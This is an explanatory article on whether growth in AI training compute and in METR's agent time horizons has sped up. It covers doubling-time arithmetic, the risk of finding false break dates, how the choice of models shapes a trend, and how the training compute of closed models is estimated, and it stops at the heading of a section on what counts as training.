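# Have AI's Growth Trends Changed Speed? Claimed Breaks in Training Compute and Agent Task Horizons

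## What a trend break is and which breaks have been claimed

The best-known measures of AI progress have grown exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor each year. One is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a single AI model. Another is the time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI agent (a model that works through a job by itself with software tools) can handle. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate of such a series. Since 2018, analysts have claimed that trend breaks occurred in training compute around 2012 and again around 2015, in time horizons in 2024, and in capabilities in late 2025 or 2026.

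### The series and their doubling times

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It excludes running the finished model. The dataset behind Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) also excludes trial runs before the final one, because developers rarely report them. Later work built on OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Better algorithms and more data also drive AI progress, but OpenAI chose compute because outsiders can often count it, while the other two are hard to track.

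Training compute varies too much between models to show clearly on an ordinary chart. Epoch AI, a research group that collects compute estimates, puts GPT-2 (2019) at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 (2020) at 3.1 × 10^23, GPT-4 (2023) at roughly 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok 4 (2025) at roughly 5 × 10^26. If Grok 4's bar were one metre high, GPT-4's would be four centimetres, GPT-3's about half a millimetre, and GPT-2's too small to see. A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase the same height, so GPT-3 sits about two-fifths of the way from GPT-2 to Grok 4, and GPT-4 about three-quarters. On this scale, a straight line means the quantity multiplies by the same factor each year, a steeper line means a larger factor, and a change in growth rate appears as a bend.

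Analysts usually state the slope as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months goes through 12/T doublings in a year, so its yearly growth factor is 2^(12/T):

- 3.4 months gives about 11.5x a year
- 3.6 months gives about 10x
- 6 months gives 4x
- 7 months gives about 3.3x
- 24 months gives about 1.4x

Shortening the doubling time by one month raises yearly growth more when the doubling time is already short. Going from 7 months to 6 raises yearly growth from 3.3x to 4x, while going from 4 months to 3 raises it from 8x to 16x. The conversion formula also makes published figures easy to check. OpenAI reported growth of more than 300,000x after 2012, which is a little over 18 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, that takes about 62 months, or just over five years, which matches the period the data cover. A two-year doubling time would have produced growth of only 7x.

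The other main series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, so it too needs a logarithmic scale.

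Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score. Steady progress on it means gaining the same number of points each year, so analysts plot it on a linear scale.

### Breaks, jumps and smooth acceleration

A series can rise above its old trend without changing its growth rate. In the invented example below, a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year until something changes after year 3.

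| Year | Steady growth | Trend break | Level jump | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 6,400 | 7,875 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 51,200 | 12,800 | 31,500 |

In a trend break, the quantity starts to quadruple every year, whereas in a level jump it quadruples once and then goes back to doubling. The two columns hold the same number in year 4, so they can't be told apart from that year alone. After the jump, the series stays exactly one year ahead of the steady path. After the break, it is one year ahead in year 4, two in year 5 and three in year 6. Under smooth acceleration, the yearly factor rises gradually from 1.5 to 4, so there is no single date when the trend changed. Fitting two straight lines to that column on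 a logarithmic scale will still produce a break date.

Real series can mix these patterns. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with other language models. On three of its four measures, two separate lines fit best, and the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the ECI could not detect a jump because it required the two lines to meet at the break date. With this method, a real jump may be counted as a steeper slope.

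### Why chance breaks are easy to find

Two lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one, because together they can match the single line exactly. With scattered data they nearly always fit slightly better, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence of a break. Formal comparisons of curves therefore penalize each added parameter. Searching for the break date makes a false break more likely, because each candidate date is another chance for random scatter to look like a bend. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates for its 2024 claim and kept the one with the smallest error.

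Economists ran into this problem decades ago. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) tested whether the growth trend of the US economy had changed at some point after the Second World War. The test allowed for a change in the trend's level, its slope or both. Christiano simulated 1,000 histories from each of two models of the economy without a break, and picked the date in each history that looked most like one. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time found a break in 65% of the histories from one model and 72% from the other. Limiting the search to a six-year window around the 1970s oil shocks lowered the false alarm rate only to 17 to 20%.

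In the textbook version of the test, a score above 3.1 is significant at the 5% level. Under one of the two models, Christiano found that the proper threshold was about 5.5 for a mid-sample date fixed in advance and 10.2 for a date chosen because it scored best. The best date in the real data, early 1950, scored 6.14. Chance would produce a score that high about 0.3% of the time according to the textbook test, but more than 40% of the time after accounting for the search for the best date.

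These percentages do not apply directly to AI, because Christiano had 158 quarterly observations and a different test, while the ECI analysis rests on 17 record-setting models. The same problem can arise in AI, though, even without a computer search. Someone who notices a bend in a chart near a famous event and then tests that date has also searched, as has someone who gets the date from a colleague who looked at the chart. Methods for handling this are now standard. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) listed tests for a break of unknown timing, and ways of estimating that timing, among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

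### The claims

Most of the claims come from OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR. METR's horizon figures depend on its task suite, which it has revised twice, as TH1.1 in January 2026 (METR, 2026) and as TH2 in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on TH2. In November 2026 METR also released a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

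| Series | Claimed date | Before | After | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2012 | doubling every 2 years (1.4x a year) | every 3.4 months (11.5x) | OpenAI |
| Training compute | 2010 to 2012 | every 20 months (1.5x) | every 6 months (4x) | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, largest systems | late 2015 to 2016 | every 6 months (4x) | every 10 months (2.3x), at a level 100 to 1,000 times higher | Epoch AI |
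| Time horizon | 2024 | every 196 days over 2019–2025 (3.6x) | every 89 days (17x) | METR |
| Time horizon | October 2024 | not stated | 40% faster | Epoch AI |
| ECI | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | Epoch AI |
| AI progress at Anthropic | 2026 | pace without help from AI | perhaps twice that pace | METR, reported by Newsroom America |

The rows in the table are less alike than they look. The 2015 claim is of a slowdown, in which the training compute of the largest systems jumped to a much higher level and then grew more slowly than that of the rest. Epoch AI itself called its division into three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions. METR's "before" figure for 2024 averages the whole period from 2019 to 2025, including the fast years, so it doesn't cleanly measure the earlier pace. The "after" figure also depends on the tasks, since the doubling time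 for models since 2024 was 109 days on the original suite rather than 89. The date of the ECI break is uncertain, with Epoch AI giving a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

The last row is a different kind of claim because it compares Anthropic's progress with what it would have been without AI's help, not with an earlier stretch of the same series. Anthropic also looks for accelerations in its own, mostly internal version of the ECI by fitting two lines to the scores over time, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. The 3.6-month doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported would be weak evidence of a new break in 2026, because it comes to about 110 days, almost exactly the pace METR's original suite already gave for models since 2024.

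### What the growth rate changes

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in forecasts. If an agent's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 35 hours after three years, which is less than a working week. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Even a one-month difference has a large effect, since doubling every five months gives 147 hours and doubling every four months gives 512.

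Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days, put the central estimate in mid-2029. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026, though they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. The gap of two years or more matters because many developers have promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, and the growth rate determines how long they have to prepare them.

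Forecasters have already had to choose between the rates. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted how long it would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a faster trend and settled on a median of 24 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

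That may well be right, but the measurement could not show which trend was correct. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous leader, which had a horizon of five hours. Its expected horizon was therefore about 6.4 hours with a 7-month doubling time and about 8.1 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. The 95% interval for its measured horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both.

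## Choosing which AI systems count in a compute trend

The measured growth rate of training compute depends on which AI systems the series includes, because most published models are small and a few are enormous. The 2018 analysis that made the subject famous used 15 models. Epoch AI's database holds 3,731, of which 1,128 meet its criteria for being notable.

### OpenAI's fifteen systems

For OpenAI's analysis, Amodei and Hernandez included results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Epoch AI counts 15 of these results. The series begins with AlexNet, a University of Toronto image-recognition network that won a major competition in September 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that DeepMind published in late 2017. OpenAI's 300,000x growth figure compares AlphaGo Zero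 with AlexNet. A straight line fitted to the whole set on a logarithmic scale gave a doubling time of 3.43 months, according to the original chart caption, which AI Impacts reproduced. OpenAI first reported 3.5 months in its text and later changed this to 3.4.

Amodei and Hernandez preferred systems that used a lot of compute because they wanted the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. They acknowledged that important breakthroughs still happened with modest amounts of compute. An appendix lists six of these, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI left all six out of its trend, while Epoch AI includes them in the list of notable models it uses for its own compute trend.

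OpenAI didn't apply the rule very strictly. The calculations behind its chart include DQN, DeepMind's system for playing Atari games, which used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet despite appearing more than a year later. DQN was well known, but it doesn't seem to have used a lot of compute for its time.

Leaving out low-compute systems can make growth look faster or slower, depending on when they appeared. Including one near the start of the period pulls down the early end of the fitted line and makes it steeper, while including one near the end makes it flatter. Five of the six systems OpenAI omitted date from 2013 and 2014, in the first half of the period, so including them would probably have shortened the doubling time. The sixth, the Transformer, would have had the opposite effect.

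### How much one system can matter

The growth rate calculated from OpenAI's own figures can change a lot depending on which system comes last. Each row below starts from AlexNet, at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days in September 2012, and ends at a different system. The publication dates come from Epoch AI.

| Last system | Published | Petaflop/s-days | Growth since AlexNet | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
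| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 | about 15,000x | 3.5 months |
| Xception, an image-recognition network | October 2016 | 5.0 | about 930x | 4.9 months |
| The Transformer | June 2017 | 0.089 | about 16x | 14 months |

The translation system and Xception came out eleven days apart, and both were on OpenAI's chart. Ending the trend with the translation system implies that compute grew almost 11x a year, while ending it with Xception implies about 5.5x. Ending it with the Transformer implies 1.8x, not far above the pace OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. Errors in the compute estimates can't explain these differences, because OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, and the translation system used almost 900 times as much compute as the Transformer.

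These two-point slopes only illustrate the problem. A fitted line uses every system in the series, so no single one has this much influence. Still, the systems at either end of the period affect the slope most, and with 15 points there are few others to balance them.

Analysts also have to decide which version of a system to count. Google had a research version of the translation system and a larger version for its product. OpenAI counted the product version. That version had trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the research version by about 32. Counting the research version would have put the system at about 2.5 petaflop/s-days and the implied doubling time at 5.4 months.

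The 300,000x figure has a similar weakness. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times its figure for AlexNet. That lengthens the implied doubling time between the two systems from 3.3 months to 5.8 months. On the newer figures, AlphaGo Zero wasn't a record, since the translation system had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Epoch AI's list includes no explanation for the change, but the lower figure may leave out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data.

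### More systems or more years

Two later analyses used larger samples and found slower growth. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) covered 57 systems published since 1957 and found a doubling time of 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper for Epoch AI covered 123 milestone systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months between September 2012 and February 2022. The samples also covered more years, so either the added systems or the added years could explain the change from 3.4 months to about 6. Both analyses separated the two effects by calculating the doubling time for OpenAI's original period from their own data.

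| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months |
| Heim | at most 29 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 31 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 months |
| Heim | at most 57 | 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months |
| Epoch AI | 93 | 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months |

Including twice as many systems from OpenAI's period lengthened the doubling time by only 0.3 months. Extending Epoch AI's data by four years added another 2 months. So most of the difference came from the extra years, and OpenAI's figure described the period it covered reasonably well.

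That makes one of Epoch AI's conclusions look too harsh. It suggested in its summary of the paper that many analyses based on OpenAI's work had been biased towards rapid developments by about a factor of two. This criticism is fair to forecasts that extended the 3.4-month rate into the 2020s, but much less fair to OpenAI's measurement of that rate.

The agreement among the three estimates for OpenAI's period is weaker evidence than it appears. Heim's dataset contains all of OpenAI's systems, and 28 of the dataset's 57 systems came out after that period, which leaves at most 29 from 1957 to 2017. Heim was therefore fitting a line to largely the same points as OpenAI. The dataset also came out of a project led by Sevilla, so the two later analyses aren't independent of each other. Epoch AI's 95% interval for the shorter period is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months it found for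 the longer one.

Epoch AI found a doubling time of 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months from then to February 2022, but 5.7 months for the two periods together. If growth had simply slowed, the combined figure would lie between the other two. It is longer than both because the trend lines for the two periods don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower.

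The first line rises so high because seven of its 31 systems, all from September 2015 or later, used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Training runs didn't suddenly shrink in 2017. Without those seven systems, the doubling time for OpenAI's period is 4.5 months. Epoch AI considered whether a single trend slowed after 2017 or a separate trend of very large systems began in late 2015, and preferred the second explanation.

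The extra years matter even more for a series that tracks only the largest training run. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the size of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run roughly 100 times as large as GPT-3's, and Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

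Lyzhov called this a severe slowdown, which is accurate for the record amount of training compute. Over much the same years, however, compute for the systems Epoch AI classes as milestones kept doubling every 4.5 months. Both can be true because, by the estimates of the time, AlphaGo Zero had used so much more compute than any other system that other developers could increase theirs quickly for years without breaking its record.

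### What makes a system notable

After OpenAI's analysis, the main compute datasets no longer required a system to use a lot of compute. Heim included publications that were important, were highly cited or set a performance record on a common benchmark. A reader suggested that OpenAI's compute requirement might by itself select for a faster trend. Heim replied that the two sets of criteria were about the same once unusually efficient models were excluded. The 6.2-month doubling time excluded those models, and including them lengthened it to about 7 months, although there were only one or two.

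For its 2022 paper, Epoch AI included a system only if it learned from data, had reported experimental results and advanced the state of the art. The system also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards hadn't had time to collect citations, so Epoch AI chose among them subjectively. It also dropped a handful of systems with very low compute, many of them from unusual fields such as poker. It picked these out by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match.

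The criteria have changed since. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's documentation counts a model as notable if it meets any of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
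- comparable historical significance, or comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The citation threshold isn't consistent even within Epoch AI's own site, since Epoch AI's *AI Models* page still gives 1,000.

The cost condition restores part of OpenAI's rule. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, so hardly any model from that time could qualify on cost, while many recent ones can. Adding expensive models only to the later part of a series should make measured growth faster. Epoch AI also prefers to list the version of a model that used the most compute.

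The benchmark condition lets in very small models. Epoch AI's list includes BERT-Large, a Google language model from October 2018 that took 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train. It also includes a University of Hyderabad language model from five weeks later that took 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP, or 1/140,000 as much. Small models trained to set records on standard text collections are common in the list for 2016 to 2019 and rare after 2022. When they drop out, average compute rises even if nobody trains a larger model, which could look like an acceleration.

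The database's coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 it had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Epoch AI says it searched most thoroughly for language and vision models developed since 2018, and found its older entries mainly in textbooks and reviews. The unevenness matters most for comparisons across 2010 or 2012, because the earlier models are the ones historians remembered and the later group includes many that may be forgotten in thirty years.

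Even so, the overall growth rate for notable models has been fairly stable, with the doubling time changing by only a few days as the dataset more than quadrupled. The 2022 paper put the doubling time at 5.6 months since 2010, based on 98 systems. The latest fit covers 428 models up to September 2025 and gives growth of 4.7x a year, or a doubling every 5.4 months, although the headline above it reads 4.4x.

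### Frontier models or all notable models

Instead of counting every notable model, analysts can track only those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It compares this frontier series with all notable models over two periods; 90% intervals are in brackets.

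| Series | 2010 to June 2020 | 2010 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 3.2x a year (2.7 to 3.8) | 4.1x a year (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Frontier models | 6.9x a year (5.9 to 8.0) | 5.3x a year (4.9 to 5.7) |

As of mid-2020, yearly growth differed by more than a factor of two between the two series, and the intervals don't come close to overlapping. Adding four more years of data raised the rate for notable models and lowered it for the frontier, so an analyst following notable models might have reported a speedup, and one following the frontier a slowdown. Epoch AI tested both series for breaks and found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed around 2018, but no reliable sign of a break among notable models as a whole.

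The frontier series is the natural choice for questions about the most capable models, such as how large the next one might be, what it might cost, or when models will pass a legal compute threshold. Most of the notable models have little bearing on these questions. But a few unusual projects can heavily influence the frontier result. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master raises estimated frontier growth since 2018 from 3.3x to 4.2x a year.

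A series made up only of record-setting systems is even more fragile, because one extreme system can keep later ones out of the series. In the 2022 paper, seven systems set a record between 2016 and 2022. Excluding the two AlphaGo systems raises the count to nine, because several later models then qualify as records. The paper cautioned against fitting trends to records for this reason. Using the top ten systems avoids most of this problem, but as more models come out each year, the top ten become a smaller and more extreme share of them. Growth among the top ten can then speed up even if typical projects grow no faster.

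The full set of notable models is better for measuring how much compute influential AI work generally uses and for checking whether growth extends beyond a few rich companies. The sample is much larger, so no single project can move the trend line far. But the measured growth rate also reflects changes in what gets published, cited and listed. Models released at the same time also differ so much in compute that release dates explain only 60% of the variation in log compute in Epoch AI's latest fit.

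Neither series was clearly better for forecasting the frontier in 2020. Growth of 3.2x a year from GPT-3, released in May 2020, gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023, while growth of 6.9x a year gives about 7 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, was trained with roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first forecast is too low by a factor of 2.6 and the second is too high by a factor of 3.3.

How an analyst defines the frontier can matter as much as the decision to use it. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from 5 to 20 and always found growth between 5.1x and 5.5x a year, so the choice of ten makes little difference. The 2022 paper, however, defined large-scale models by how far their training compute exceeded the average for their time. That definition gives 3.7x a year instead of 5.3x when applied to the 2024 data. Epoch AI now calls any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "large-scale". A fixed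 minimum like this is a poor basis for a growth rate, because it removes the smaller models from the early years and makes the trend look flatter.

Narrower groups can instead make growth look too fast. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Epoch AI thinks this was mostly because language models started small and were catching up to the overall frontier, which they reached around 2020. After that, training compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5x a year. OpenAI's flagship GPT models give an even higher rate, 10.9x a year, but there are only five of them, and the 90% interval runs from 4x to 63x.

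## Estimating training compute that developers do not publish

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so many points in these series are estimates. When a developer describes the model and its training well, outsiders can usually estimate its compute to within a factor of three. For closed models, whose developers don't publish their size, data or compute, an estimate can be off by a factor of ten or more. These errors are a bigger problem for claims of recent trend breaks than for the claimed break around 2012.

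### Counting operations or chip time

To learn from an example, a neural network runs a forward pass, which computes an answer, and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network's connections. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on one example takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone. An analyst who knows the network's design can count the operations in one forward pass, multiply by three, and then multiply by the number of examples and the number of times each was used in training.

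OpenAI counted AlexNet's operations this way:

- One forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Each is a multiplication and an addition, so that makes 1.5 billion FLOP.
- Including the backward pass, training takes 4.5 billion FLOP per image.
- Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which makes 108 million image passes.
- These rounded figures multiply out to 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

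The other method ignores the network's design and starts from the chips. AlexNet's developers reported training it for five to six days on two graphics cards:

- Each card could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, so the pair could perform 3.16 trillion.
- Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that training used 33% of this peak, or about 1.04 trillion operations a second. This share is called utilization.
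- Over 5.5 days, that makes about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two estimates differ by about 7%. OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems, and those pairs differ by roughly 10% to 40%. But the agreement depends partly on judgement. For DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition system, OpenAI assumed 50% utilization instead of its usual 33%. At 33%, the two estimates would have differed by almost a factor of two. OpenAI may have had good reason for the change, since it departed from 33% when it had more specific information.

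OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of 2 or 3 only for systems since 2012. For the older systems it added later, it aimed to be within about a factor of ten. Computer designs varied more in earlier decades, and many papers left out hardware details.

A language model's training compute can be estimated as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds about 4 more.

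Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Those two figures give an estimate of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also published the chip time, about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming 40% utilization, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the chip time, about 8% less.

Both methods can produce large errors. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so the shortcut should count only their active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion at a time, so using the full number would overstate its compute almost elevenfold. The chip method relies on the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format used in training. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical model on one chip for a week but did not report the format, and Epoch AI says the format could change the estimate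 by a factor of four.

### Estimating closed models

Many developers of leading models do not publish a model's parameter and token counts, or the chips and training time used. In these cases, Epoch AI looks for indirect evidence. For GPT-4, it used second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's price for chip time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

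When even that evidence is missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

To test the method, Epoch AI applied it to open models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method overestimates the training compute of any model that performs unusually well for the amount it used.

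Estimating training compute from benchmark scores could create a false trend break. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate the compute of newer ones by a growing margin, which would look like faster growth on a chart. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models either, because they also use extra compute when answering.

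Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence grades, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | the developer states the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | within 10x either way | a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | within 31x either way | the compute of models with similar capabilities |

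The lowest grade, "speculative", allows a very wide range. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. Taken literally, the grade means that GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, could be anywhere from about twice GPT-3's to more than Grok 4's. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size. On another page, Epoch AI calls the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

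### Current estimates for models of 2025 and 2026

Two Epoch AI lists cover many of the leading models of 2025. One includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, through the middle of that year. The other includes the notable models used in Epoch AI's latest growth estimate, through September.

| Model | List of models above 10^25 FLOP | List of notable models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
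| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comment on its cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | probably benchmark scores for the lower figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | not listed | comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | not listed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Grok 3's resources and an assumed increase |
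| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | no figure, but probably above 10^25 | not listed | performance and the developers' resources |

The lists disagree about GPT-4.5 by more than a factor of three. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30 to 50% utilization, the low ends of these ranges give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ends about 7 × 10^26. The lower of the two published figures is below this range, so the higher one looks more plausible.

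The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At the usual 30 to 50% utilization, that much chip time would produce 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 57% utilization, unless part of the training used a faster, less precise number format.

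Epoch AI has not published a figure for GPT-5's training compute, but it concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run.

### Why the same error matters more for a recent break

If the compute estimate for one of two models is wrong by a factor of three, the measured growth between them is off by about 1.6 doublings, since 2^1.6 is roughly 3. With a tenfold error, it is off by 3.3 doublings. The effect on the estimated doubling time depends on how many doublings really took place.

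| Period | True doubling time | Doublings | With a threefold error at one end | With a tenfold error at one end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 years | 24 months | 26.5 | 22.6 to 25.5 months | 21.3 to 27.4 months |
| 61 months | 3.4 months | 18 | 3.1 to 3.7 months | 2.9 to 4.2 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 3 | 3.9 to 12.7 months | 2.8 months to no growth at all |

The top two rows roughly match the periods OpenAI compared, 1959 to 2012 and 2012 to 2017. Even tenfold errors can't make a two-year doubling time look like one of 3.4 months, so the claim that growth sped up around 2012 doesn't depend on precise estimates. But over 18 months, a threefold error could make steady growth look like a sharp acceleration or a slump. Epoch AI allows errors of that size even in estimates with its best grade, and estimates for many recent closed models don't get that grade.

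Epoch AI's lists give two different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. With the higher estimate, compute for OpenAI's largest models grew tenfold in that time, doubling every 7 months, which looks like steady growth. With the lower estimate, it grew threefold, doubling every 15 months, which looks like a marked slowdown.

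Using more models helps if their errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in a fitted line. Epoch AI assumes that the figures in its growth estimate are unbiased. This assumption is less safe for closed models, because most are recent and analysts often estimate their compute in similar ways. If all the estimates after a certain date were three times too high, the chart would show a one-time jump in compute that never happened.

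### Models with no estimate

Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. Many of the others are obscure, and leaving them out would matter little for the frontier. But eight of the 33 models listed as above 10^25 FLOP also have no figure, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

Epoch AI drops any model without a compute estimate before fitting its growth trend. The last ten models that remain, released between May and September 2025, include Grok 4, two open models from OpenAI, a Google DeepMind weather model and several Chinese models, but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Nine of the ten used less compute than GPT-4 had used in 2023, which reflects which developers publish details more than how much compute the industry was using.

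If developers have become more secretive about their largest runs, the series will understate recent growth and could show a slowdown even if those runs kept growing at the old rate. A frontier series is especially sensitive to this because a few missing models can change its top ranks. The series could also overstate growth if developers publicized only their largest runs, as xAI has sometimes done.

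Larger runs than Grok 4's are possible by now. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Training there for three months at 40% utilization would use about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Neither fact shows that anyone has completed such a run, because companies also need the chips for experiments and for serving customers.

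Epoch AI has also extrapolated past growth to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its list up to September 2025 has three such models. The projection covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so a shortfall in 2027 could mean that growth has slowed or just that developers have published less.

### What to count as training

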